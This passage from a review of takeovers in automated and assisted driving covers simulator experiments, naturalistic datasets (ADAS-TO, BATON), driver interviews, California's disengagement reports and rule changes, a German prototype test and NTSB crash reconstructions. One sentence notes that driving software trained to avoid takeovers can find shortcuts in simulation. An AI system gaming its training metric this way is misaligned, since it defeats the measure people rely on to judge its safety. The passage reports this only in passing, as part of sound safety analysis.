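When drivers take over, researchers most often report how quickly they did it. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments. Part of this variation reflects how much time the drivers had. Liang and colleagues also review an experiment in which people took over in 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds available, and in 2.9 seconds when they had 7. Drivers with little time tend to take over quickly but drive poorly because they overreact, so a short takeover time may mean that the driver was either alert or frightened.

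Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that a takeover within the time budget is not necessarily safe. Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h issues a takeover request when it is 80 metres from a stationary vehicle, which leaves 4 seconds. The driver brakes after 2.5 seconds, well within the budget. By then the car has covered 50 metres and has 30 left. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 33 metres to stop, so it hits the other vehicle at about 23 km/h.

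Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore propose measuring the *time to control*, which runs until the driver no longer needs to brake to avoid a collision. They compare it with a *safe time budget*, which runs until the last moment before a collision. In their traffic simulations, this comparison identified dangerous conflicts and virtual crashes that the older comparison had missed.

The quality of a takeover is harder to define than its speed. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators from the literature and found no agreed standard. Hard braking, for instance, can alarm everyone on board yet produce a long minimum time-to-collision, which seems to be a sign of a good takeover because the car never came close to hitting anything. The earlier reviews that supplied many of the indicators focus on the car's motion and the driver's reaction times, and give less attention to workload and comfort.

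The July 2026 experiment shows that effort can change independently of performance. Azimi and colleagues timed each takeover from the driver's first input until the hazard was no longer a threat. With no second task, this took about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 9 for a crashed car blocking a lane. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 metres per second squared, compared with 2.1 for the crashed car. Yet the workload ratings for the two hazards did not differ reliably. The memory task changed the ratings but left the duration of the takeover almost unchanged. The simulator recorded the car's motion only once a second, which is too coarse for comparing small differences but adequate for a gap of six seconds.

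*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* reports that drivers under no time pressure took much longer to resume control than drivers in earlier experiments, and that their workload scores suggested a level neither too high nor too low. A system that gave its drivers plenty of time would therefore compare poorly on takeover time but well on workload.

Drivers may not be fully ready even after they have taken over. Pipkorn tested 30 people on public roads, and all of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds of the request. But for up to 15 seconds after the request, they looked at the road less than in ordinary driving, partly because the request had drawn their eyes to the instrument panel.

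## What takeovers look like in everyday driving

In an experiment, researchers usually know why a driver had to take over because they arranged it. On ordinary roads, drivers choose when to take over, and the log doesn't record their reasons. Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset contains 16,446 of these everyday takeovers, by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Many of the recordings came from volunteers whose cars carry a device running openpilot, the open-source driver assistance software used in the attack simulations. Openpilot was helping to drive in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the manufacturer's own system was on and the device only recorded.

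### What a raw count contains

Software searched the logs for times when driver assistance switched from on to off, with a minimum time in each state, and saved 20 seconds of road video and vehicle data around each switch. Simple rules flagged likely turns, lane changes and stops, and reviewers checked the clips by eye.

| What the driver was doing | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following a vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
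| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 | 16% |
| Something unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

Wang and Zhou analyzed only the takeovers in the top row, which final checks reduced to 6,206 events. Three-fifths of the original takeovers were turns, stops and lane changes that the driver would also have had to make in a car without assistance. If a software update halved the takeovers in the top row, the raw count would fall by only 19%. The count would fall by 30% if the driver kept the old software but moved to a route with half as many turns, stops and lane changes.

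The 6,206 takeovers include some that weren't needed. The top row, for example, includes takeovers by drivers who just wanted to go a little faster. A driver who brakes for a red light that the system can't recognise is making a planned stop, but that takeover may also have prevented a crash.

The sorting is fairly rough. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time. After correcting for chance matches, the agreement was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team didn't record who reviewed which clip, so the same person may have labelled some clips twice. If people watching video disagree this often about what a driver was doing, a rule based on the turn signal and steering angle is unlikely to settle it.

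### When a takeover begins and when the danger ends

In 65.6% of the retained takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so it makes little difference to the measured length of a takeover whether timing starts when the driver acts or when the system disengages.

The order matters more for working out who ended the automation, but the log can be misleading on this. The order depends on the system's software as well as the driver, and pressing a cancel button doesn't register as pedal or steering input. Wang and Zhou counted 308 disengagements while a car was closing on the vehicle ahead. Braking came first in 209, steering in 18 and the accelerator in 15. In another 54, the only recorded input came more than two seconds before the disengagement, and in the remaining 12 there was no recorded input.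 Those 12 could be button presses or cases where the system disengaged by itself.

The danger often continues after the system is off. In 2,031 of the retained takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

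It would be easy to conclude that drivers make things worse by taking over, but the arithmetic of braking accounts for much of this. While the gap is shrinking,

change in TTC per second = −1 + gap × relative braking ÷ (closing speed)²

where relative braking is how much harder the following car brakes than the one ahead. Take a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, which gives a TTC of 5 seconds. Without any braking, the TTC falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when relative braking passes 6² ÷ 30, or 1.2 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at a gentle 0.9 would stop closing with 10 metres to spare, yet the TTC would fall at first.

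A calm, successful takeover can lower the time to collision (TTC). Wang and Zhou also chose these 2,031 events because the gap was still shrinking, so in most of them TTC was bound to fall before the brakes took effect. Among all 3,827 events with a valid TTC both before and after the takeover, it fell in 62.5%. Nobody knows what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

The danger typically passed about 2.1 seconds after disengagement, meaning that the TTC had returned to its earlier level or the gap had stopped shrinking. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the events were resolved within five seconds, but they directly observed a resolution in only half. The vehicle ahead disappeared from the recordings in 772 of the 2,031 events, and the estimate assumes that these would have ended like the others. If all of those vehicles had turned off or changed lanes, the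 share resolved within five seconds would be 88%.

A log that ends at the switch to manual control leaves out much of the driver's work. Braking tends to peak around the switch and then fade, but steering stays active for several seconds more.

Most of these takeovers were not close calls. The median minimum time to collision (TTC) across the retained takeovers was 12.8 seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds after it. Wang and Zhou could check 3,662 takeovers for a TTC below 2 seconds, and found it in 142 of them, or about 4%. They also reviewed 749 events flagged for signs of trouble, such as hard braking or a car far from the middle of its lane. In 323 of these, the car was closing fast on the vehicle ahead, and in 17% of those the driver braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but was missing from the recorded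 data, or appeared there late or in a way that didn't match. The assistance system may have failed to detect it, or the recording may be at fault. A takeover count gives these events the same weight as routine ones, such as a driver easing off behind a slow lorry.

### Where drivers look when the system switches itself off

ADAS-TO has no camera on the driver, so evidence on gaze comes from fourteen people in the Boston area who each drove a Cadillac for a month. The car's Super Cruise system lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. Over 5,514 miles of assisted driving, the system started 265 disengagements, about one every 21 miles. In 187 of them, the system had been on for at least 10 seconds and the video clearly showed the driver's eyes and hands.

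| Average share of glances | 10 seconds before | 10 seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 80% | 69% |
| Instrument panel | 6% | 24% |
| Centre console, phone or lap | 8% | 3% |

Drivers stopped whatever else they were doing, but then looked at the dashboard, presumably to find out what had happened. Most had at least one hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds, but their glances at the road did not begin to recover until 6.1 seconds after the warning. Drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who already had a hand there. Pipkorn also found that drivers tended to look at the instrument panel after takeover requests on public roads.

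The 1.2 seconds from ADAS-TO fall inside this period of looking at the dashboard, but the two findings come from different kinds of events. A driver who brakes because the vehicle ahead is getting close is already looking at it, whereas the Cadillac drivers were responding to a message. Their cars also kept steering until they took over, and cruise control stayed on in 89% of the events. The overlap would be dangerous if a system disengaged just as the traffic ahead slowed down, but neither set of recordings shows how often that happens.

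### The reasons drivers give

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024), 17 Porsche employees commuted for a week with a cruise control that adjusted the car's speed for speed limits, bends and the vehicle ahead. The drivers still steered, so the system was Level 1. After each intervention, they recorded the reason on a phone. They intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

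When each driver counts equally, 53.7% of the interventions were due to personal preference. Another 27.7% were for traffic situations the system isn't designed to handle, such as red lights and giving way, and 12.3% corrected wrong information, such as a misread speed limit. On straight roads, most preference interventions raised the speed above the legal limit, and these made up between a fifth and a quarter of all interventions. A car that let its driver speed would need fewer interventions but would hardly be safer. Many of these speed increases wouldn't count as takeovers in ADAS-TO, since raising the set speed with a lever leaves the system on.

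This study is also one of the few to link interventions on the road to what drivers thought of the system. Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied, with a rank correlation of −0.60 (where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). For interventions in situations the system wasn't designed to handle, the correlation was only −0.32, which could be due to chance. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for not doing what it was never meant to do. With 17 people, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance. Satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to workload, because a sluggish car may annoy a driver yet be easy to supervise.

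Interviews cover a wider range of reasons. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) analysed interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early test version of Tesla's system for city streets. She identified 35 reasons and used software to count how often a term for each one came up within ten words of a term for disengaging. The numbers below are counts of mentions, so talkative drivers contribute more.

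| Reason | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Turns, other than left turns across oncoming traffic | 186 |
| Obstacles, other road users and similar events | 149 |
| The driver expected the system to fail | 138 |
| Slip roads and places where lanes merge or split | 87 |
| Heavy or complex traffic | 80 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| New or faulty software | 35 |
| Discomfort of passengers | 28 |
| Frustration and stress | 17 |
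| Enjoyment of driving by hand | 17 |
| Tiredness or alcohol | 7 |

When a driver expects a failure and steps in first, nobody finds out whether the system would have handled the situation. One man recalled that his passenger thought the car would have made the turn, though it looked scary. Nordhoff accepts that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. They still took effort, as did moments of doubt, even when the driver then left the system on.

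The less common answers near the bottom of the table are more relevant to burden. Nordhoff and De Winter quote several drivers who turn FSD Beta off when tired because supervising it takes more attention than driving. Another driver said, "I don't want to babysit the car, so I'd rather just drive myself." Once the system is off, the rest of the trip adds no assisted miles or takeovers. Even a very tiring system could therefore have a low takeover rate if only rested drivers used it, and only on easy roads.

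Most people may not be careful about when they disengage partial automation. In a survey of people who use it, *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% said they disengage it when they don't trust it and 68% when driving is fun, but only 22% when they notice they are getting sleepy. A sleepy driver who leaves the system on keeps adding assisted miles and may take over less often than an alert driver would.

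### Distrust and driving style

Some takeovers have no single trigger. The car follows a little too closely, or brakes a little late, until the driver has had enough. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, model this as a running total that grows every tenth of a second:

new total = old total + *d* × mismatch + random noise

The mismatch combines how late the trip is running with how far the car's following distance and speed differ from what the driver would choose. The driver's sensitivity is *d*, and the driver takes over when the accumulated total passes a personal threshold. If *d* is 1, the mismatch is a steady 0.2 and the threshold is 50, the driver takes over after 25 seconds. Halving the mismatch doubles this to 50 seconds, so a stretch of traffic that lasts 40 seconds would produce no takeover. A small change in driving style can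 therefore have a large effect on the number of takeovers.

Zhong and colleagues call the running total distrust, though they calculate it from driving style and lateness. Apart from noise, the total can only grow, so every driver would eventually take over on a long enough drive, and an hour of good driving would restore none of the lost trust. This seems too pessimistic.

The model was fitted to data from a simulator experiment that recruited 48 people. Drivers took over in 34 of the 48 automated drives analysed, 19 times from a cautious driving style and 15 times from an aggressive one. A more cautious car didn't obviously lead to fewer takeovers. Participants were also promised a bonus for arriving within three minutes, which gave them a reason to take over from a slow car even if they trusted it.

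Zhong and colleagues then trained a controller to drive more like a person. In 2,000 simulated runs, it had over 12% fewer interventions than one standard controller and over 30% fewer than another. But the simulated drivers decided when to intervene by the same formula that the controller had learned to satisfy, so real drivers might intervene more often. RAIL's low DRA has a similar problem. Fewer voluntary takeovers could still help other people on the road, because drivers in the experiment often slowed sharply as they took control. When Zhong and colleagues simulated five cars following these drivers, the disturbance grew as it passed from car to car.

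ADAS-TO offers some support from real roads. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to how hard people brake after they take over:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

*Looming* is the closing speed divided by the gap, so it rises as a collision gets nearer. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second closes a 30-metre gap at 6 metres per second, so its looming is 0.2 per second and the formula gives braking of about 2.8 metres per second squared. Wang and Zhou applied the formula to the second before each moment of assisted driving to see how much closer the car had come than it would have with a typical human braking. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

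Drivers seem to take over more when the car brakes later than they would. Adding a measure of this delay only slightly improved the model's ability to tell which moments led to a disengagement, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The speeds and distances alone contained most of the useful information.

### Predicting takeovers from the log

A car that could predict a takeover might slow down early or make the change of control smoother. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, tests such prediction using road video, video of the driver and vehicle data. The dataset was first released in April 2026 and has since grown to 204.9 hours of driving by 173 people. The tests use a fixed subset from 150 drivers, with 1,793 takeovers and 1,800 *handovers*, in which the driver switches assistance on. Some form of assistance was on for 88.8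 hours of this subset, so drivers took over about 20 times per hour of assisted driving.

In the main test, a program receives five seconds of data and must predict whether control will change in the next three seconds. A program that raised the alarm constantly would catch every change, so Wang and colleagues compare results at a limit of one false alarm per hour.

| Task | Share of events caught |
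|---|---|
| Takeovers, with the driver's pedal and steering inputs visible | 28% |
| Takeovers, at least one second before the driver acts, with those inputs hidden | At most 2% |
| Handovers | 7% |

The program caught about 61 of the 217 takeovers in the test drives (28%), with about 16 false alarms. Most of its warnings would be correct, but it is largely detecting that the driver has already started to brake or steer. When it was tested on predicting takeovers before the driver acted, it caught 2 of 92. Adding up to 60 seconds of earlier data didn't help much, and neither did more elaborate models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recorded signals contain little advance information about takeovers, and that better measurements of gaze or physiology might add some.

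BATON's labels may be part of the difficulty. They are generated automatically from signals that show whether steering assistance and cruise control are active. Unlike ADAS-TO, BATON doesn't separate planned manoeuvres from other takeovers, so a program has to predict a turn into a supermarket car park and a swerve around a cyclist as if they were the same kind of event.

Automatic labels also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the driver. BATON counts a takeover only when both forms of assistance are off. Most of the Cadillac's disengagements would not count under that rule, because cruise control stayed on. Filters for brief or repeated changes then cut the number of switch-offs by about a fifth, from 2,224 to 1,793. In 92.5% of the takeovers, the software detected the driver braking, accelerating or steering in the preceding three seconds. Wang and colleagues treat the rest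 as started by the system, though that group would presumably include drivers who pressed a cancel button. Software can consistently label a change of control, and usually the action that came before it, but the driver or somebody judging from the video has to supply the reason.

### What the road data leave out

Neither ADAS-TO nor BATON includes a workload questionnaire, a secondary task or physiological recordings. BATON's cabin video might show a driver looking away, but it can't show how tiring the drive felt. Simulator studies can record both how people drive and how they feel about it. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, asked 24 drivers for ratings after every short drive and found that those who steered against the car more felt less understood by it. On real roads, a single question at the end of each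 trip would let researchers check whether trips with fewer takeovers felt easier.

The drivers are also unusual. Someone who installs an openpilot device and shares the recordings probably knows more about driver assistance than most car owners, and may be more willing to test what it can do. Nordhoff recruited through online forums, and 91% of her interviewees were men. Some described trying each software update on the same stretch of road, so some of their takeovers come from curiosity. Trained safety drivers also intervene because it's their job.

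A few people can also dominate a dataset. Five drivers account for 31% of the hours in BATON's tests, while 80 of the 150 drivers contributed less than half an hour each. In ADAS-TO, Wang and Zhou found that the link between late braking and disengagement held when they excluded the five drivers who contributed the most data. That link, like the fall in time-to-collision after disengagement, probably applies to other drivers better than any takeover rate does.

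ADAS-TO can't be used to calculate a takeover rate because its clips cover only the seconds around each takeover, not the hours in between. For the same reason, it has no clips of drivers who should have taken over but didn't.

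## Reports from public-road testing

Unlike ADAS-TO, California's test reports can be used to calculate a rate, because each company gave its total miles for the year along with its disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required the reports from 2014 until 28 April 2026, when its new rules ended them.

### What counted as a disengagement

Justia's online copy of the *California Code of Regulations* contains the old definition of a disengagement. Switching off autonomous mode counted if a failure of the technology "is detected", or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. If nobody was at the wheel, switching it off counted when this was necessary for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. A takeover to park at the end of a shift did not need to be reported.

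For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, who or what started the disengagement, and the cause in plain language. It also reported each car's monthly mileage, but not the hours driven or how long the human stayed in control.

The department has described the old rule in different ways. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a press release, refers to a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, describes the old one as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the regulation. Companies presumably could also have read the rule in several ways.

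Only companies with a testing permit had to report. In June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Six had received a permit to test without a driver. Companies did not have to report driving on private roads, in other states or in simulations, or driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer its cars or rides to the public.

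Driver assistance was also exempt, and still is. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new regulations, defines an autonomous vehicle as one designed to operate at Level 3, 4 or 5 without a person controlling or monitoring it. A Level 2 car needs its driver to monitor it, so the rules don't cover it. A Level 4 prototype still counts as an autonomous vehicle when it has a safety driver.

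The state's records cover test drivers but not owners of cars with driver assistance, although both have to watch the road, supervise the system and be ready to take over at once. But test drivers have special training and are at work, so these reports are only a rough guide to how often an ordinary driver would step in.

### The last annual figures

The last annual reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in that time, nearly half of them with no driver. In the previous twelve months they drove 4.5 million miles, 12% of them driverless, according to figures in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

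Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group critical of the robotaxi industry, took the totals for three developers from the department's data. The last two columns of the table are derived from its figures.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
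| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The interval accounts for chance variation in the number of disengagements. If disengagements occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. Zoox had 20 disengagements. An average of 12.2 a year would produce 20 or more only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 30.9 would produce 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing Zoox's miles by those two averages gives the ends of the interval, 99,000 and 39,000 miles per disengagement.

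More events give a narrower interval. Nuro drove about an eighth as far as Zoox, but its rate is known more precisely because it had twelve times as many disengagements. All three intervals are probably too narrow, since disengagements aren't really independent. For example, one software fault can cause a disengagement at the same junction every morning for a week.

Mileage figures also don't show how long people spent watching. Suppose the cars averaged 15 mph and always had a safety driver on board. Someone working 40 hours a week would then have a reportable disengagement about once a week at Nuro, once every 32 weeks at Waymo and once every two years at Zoox. The Zoox driver would have to stay alert throughout those two years, perhaps making some precautionary takeovers that the company didn't have to report.

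### Why the rates do not rank the companies

Since the three intervals don't overlap, chance is a poor explanation for the differences. But Poisson intervals account only for random variation in a count, not for differences in what the companies counted or where they drove, so these results don't show that Zoox had the safest car. The California DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

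Zoox would have had about the same disengagement rate as Waymo if it had reported 63 disengagements in the year instead of 20. A somewhat broader view of when "safe operation" requires a takeover could easily have added those 43 reports, which amount to fewer than one a week across its whole fleet.

The choice of roads could also change a company's disengagement rate. If software disengaged once every 60,000 miles on quiet streets and once every 6,000 miles downtown, a company that drove 90% of its test miles on quiet streets would average about 31,600 miles per disengagement. Another company with identical software, but half of its miles downtown, would average about 10,900. The old reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so nobody could use them to correct for this difference.

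Nuro's rate is 30 times Waymo's. That difference is harder to dismiss, but the figures still can't distinguish weaker software from harder routes or more cautious drivers.

An average can also hide a particular weakness. Waymo's disengagement rate improved in 2025, but in November 2026 the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. According to Waymo, the latest freeway incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in a crash count either. The company said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so the ban brings back human supervision on those drives.

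### A count with the causes attached

A much smaller test in Germany provides information missing from the California totals. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 rides in a Volkswagen van running Autoware, a free software package for automated driving. Over four days in September 2025, the van drove itself for 236 km on a suburban route of city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway.

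The count included every unplanned takeover in which a safety driver or remote operator changed how the van was moving. There were 30 in 378 minutes, or 0.127 per kilometre and 4.76 per hour. With so few events, the 95% interval for the hourly rate is wide, from 3.2 to 6.8.

An expert then went through the recordings to find the cause of each one.

| Cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
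| Perception | 12 | The van lost track of an object (8) or misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | It got stuck behind vehicles parked in its lane (6) or didn't allow for traffic hidden from view (2) |
| Safety driver | 6 | The driver stepped in although the van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | The software lost its connection to the vehicle |
| Localisation | 1 | The van's estimate of its own position drifted by about 2 metres |

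Because the causes are known, the takeovers on these drives can be recounted under other rules. Leaving out the six unnecessary ones reduces the count from 30 to 24. In seven more, the van had stopped safely but couldn't continue, six times because of parked vehicles and once because it didn't recognise a green light. It is debatable whether safety required a takeover in those cases, and excluding them leaves 17. Only four, all caused by hardware or localisation problems, were plainly malfunctions. The average distance between disengagements is therefore 7.9, 9.8, 13.9 or 59 km, depending on which takeovers are counted.

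That range is wider than the gap between Waymo and Zoox. Yet even 59 km is only about 1/500 of Waymo's average, so definitions can't explain most of the difference between a university prototype and a commercial robotaxi. Disengagement rates are useful for distinguishing systems that differ this much, but a threefold difference between two mature systems could be due to definitions.

Hourly rates based on so few disengagements can vary widely. Over the four days, the van had two disengagements in 81 minutes of driving during one hour of the day and three in 17 minutes during another, a rate about seven times as high. Seegert and colleagues found no significant effect of the time of day, so the difference may be due to chance.

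Disengagements were concentrated at low speeds, near traffic lights and stationary objects, where the van added minutes to the total but few kilometres.

The traffic light results also show how good test scores can still mean a lot of takeovers. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. Each ride included about a dozen lights, so a disengagement occurred at a light once every six or seven rides.

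In five of the six unnecessary takeovers, the van was approaching an object that it had detected, but the driver had no good way of knowing that. In eight other cases the van had lost track of something, and in one of these it began to accelerate towards a bus. Waiting to be sure in all 13 cases would have avoided five unnecessary takeovers but delayed the other eight. Seegert and colleagues recommend showing the driver more clearly how confident the system is, which seems a better remedy than asking drivers to be more patient.

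Each ride also took three people: the safety driver, an operator who monitored the software, and a remote operator, who resolved five of the deadlocks. The rate of 4.76 per hour does not account for the number of people involved.

The causes are less certain than the count because one expert assigned them from the recordings, without interviewing the drivers. All the rides used the same route. But a reader who disagrees with the classification can recalculate the rate, which is seldom possible with the California totals.

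### The link to crashes

If disengagements are a sign of danger, companies with more of them per mile should also have more crashes per mile. The connection can be written as

crashes per mile = disengagements per mile × crashes per disengagement

Disengagements predict crashes well only if the ratio of crashes to disengagements is fairly stable. It doesn't appear to be, since the figures from Xu and colleagues range from one crash for every 178 disengagements to roughly one for every 1,500. Waymo's 174 disengagements in 2025 would correspond to about one crash at the first rate and about 0.1 at the second.

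Neither ratio means that the disengagements led to the crashes, since each is one total divided by another. A company that drives more test miles will tend to have more of both, even if they are otherwise unrelated, so a useful comparison has to use rates. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

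Many crashes don't involve a disengagement. The California State Assembly paper cites an analysis in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. A car that brakes for no good reason may be hit from behind before its safety driver can intervene. In 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into inappropriate hard braking by cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, and Cruise later recalled its software. Some crashes are directly linked to a disengagement, as when a test car from the developer Pony.ai crashed in 2021 within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down.

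Good supervision further weakens the statistical link between disengagements and crashes. A safety driver who steps in early adds a disengagement and may prevent a crash, so a careful team can have more disengagements and fewer crashes. The crash rate in supervised testing measures the car and the driver together. An engineer who wants to know how the car would perform alone may learn more from the takeovers that were needed, if someone can separate them from the rest.

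### Early warning and its side effects

Crashes are also too rare for a small test programme to learn much from them. Kalra and Paddock explained the problem in 2016 for RAND, an American research organisation. Consumer Watchdog quotes a RAND report as concluding that automated cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety.

The arithmetic is fairly simple. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, in something over 3 trillion miles of driving, which is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose an automated fleet has had no deaths so far. To be 95% confident that it is no more dangerous than ordinary traffic, it must have driven far enough that ordinary traffic would have had a 95% chance of at least one death:

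1 − exp(−miles × death rate) = 0.95

The answer is about 250 million miles. All the test cars in California together, at their 2025 pace, would need almost 28 years.

Changes show up much sooner in disengagements. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024, or one every 2,044 miles, and one every 646 miles in 2025. In 20,000 miles of testing, that would be about 10 disengagements at the 2024 rate and about 31 at the 2025 rate. Nuro drove that far roughly every seven weeks, so its engineers could have noticed the change within two months.

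The reason for the change is less clear. Consumer Watchdog takes the figures as evidence that the technology is unproven. But Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a move to a new vehicle or busier streets could raise the disengagement rate even if the software had not got worse. Comparing a company's rate with its own earlier rates removes some of the differences in reporting, but only if its tests stay much the same.

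Publishing the figures also gives companies a reason to lower them. They could do this by improving the software, but also by choosing easier roads, reading the rule more narrowly, or telling safety drivers to wait a little longer before stepping in. Driving software trained to avoid takeovers can find similar shortcuts in simulation, and companies have at least as much to gain from them. The German test suggests how risky waiting could be, since drivers can't tell in advance which takeovers are unnecessary. None of this proves that companies in California used such shortcuts.

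The California DMV ended the reports for a related reason, concluding that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. The companies had argued for this change and had an obvious interest in it, but a fifth of the German takeovers were unnecessary, so the complaint has some substance. The decision ended a series of annual figures going back more than a decade that, despite its faults, allowed people outside the companies to follow one developer over time.

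### The rules in December 2026

Several narrower reports have replaced the old one.

| Report | What a company must report | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a person takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and Level 3 cars in public use |
| Immobilisations | A car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless tests, and Level 4 and 5 cars in public use |
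| Hard braking | The system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | All tests |
| Miles | Distance driven in autonomous mode | All tests and cars in public use |
| Collisions | The same crash reports that companies send to NHTSA | All tests and cars in public use |

Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the collision rules applied from 28 April, monthly reports on the other items began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports for cars in public use were due by 30 September. The department doesn't appear to have published any figures from these reports yet. The last disengagement reports stopped at November 2025, so there is probably a gap of several months with no official count of takeovers.

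The report on system failures is the closest to the old report. Companies must now include a failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened, so they can't use simulations to shorten the list. Waymo had described using simulations to estimate what would have followed a takeover. Under the new rule, takeovers made just to be safe no longer count, so companies are no longer penalized for caution.

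What counts as a failure depends on judgement. Under the California DMV definition, a failure has to prevent the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". It's unclear whether that includes a car that mistakes one red light for green and otherwise drives perfectly. The German van had four plain malfunctions and 20 other errors or deadlocks, so a company could report either 4 or 24 failures, depending on how broadly it read the definition.

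The braking report resembles the disturbance rate used in simulations, for which Huang and colleagues set the same limit of 5 metres per second squared. It avoids one flaw in that measure by excluding hard braking by a safety driver. Companies must also give the distance to the object and the closing speed, which are enough to calculate the time-to-collision. The report also has an entry for braking with no recognised object, which should help identify needless stops. It doesn't record cases where a car should have braked but didn't.

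Immobilisation reports include how long the car blocked the lane and who moved it. Disengagement reports missed the work of dealing with stopped cars, much of which falls on people who never agreed to supervise a car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly paper, dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

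Remote staff can also advise a stuck car without driving it. If the car then continues by itself, the stop doesn't seem to meet the definition of an immobilisation, although the list of ways to move a car does include a remote assistant's command. A company could therefore have few immobilisations even if its remote staff often help cars.

None of the new reports measures workload, but the mileage report may give the best indication of how much supervision testing requires. It separates miles driven with a safety driver from driverless miles. In the year to November 2024, safety drivers supervised 3.9 million miles in California. At an average of 15 mph, that is about 263,000 hours of supervision, or a year of full-time work for about 130 people, regardless of how many disengagements occurred.

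## Crashes in which the takeover was missing or late

Much of what is known about missed takeovers on real roads comes from crash investigations, because takeover logs leave them out. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combines data from the cars' recorders with police evidence, phone records and medical tests. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs two crashes eight days apart in 2024. Both involved BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks where they are looking.

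### Two BlueCruise crashes

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at almost 75 mph in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. It hit a Honda that had stopped in the lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead, whose car had no cruise control, had changed lanes to avoid it. The recorders show no braking or evasive steering by the Ford or its driver before the impact.

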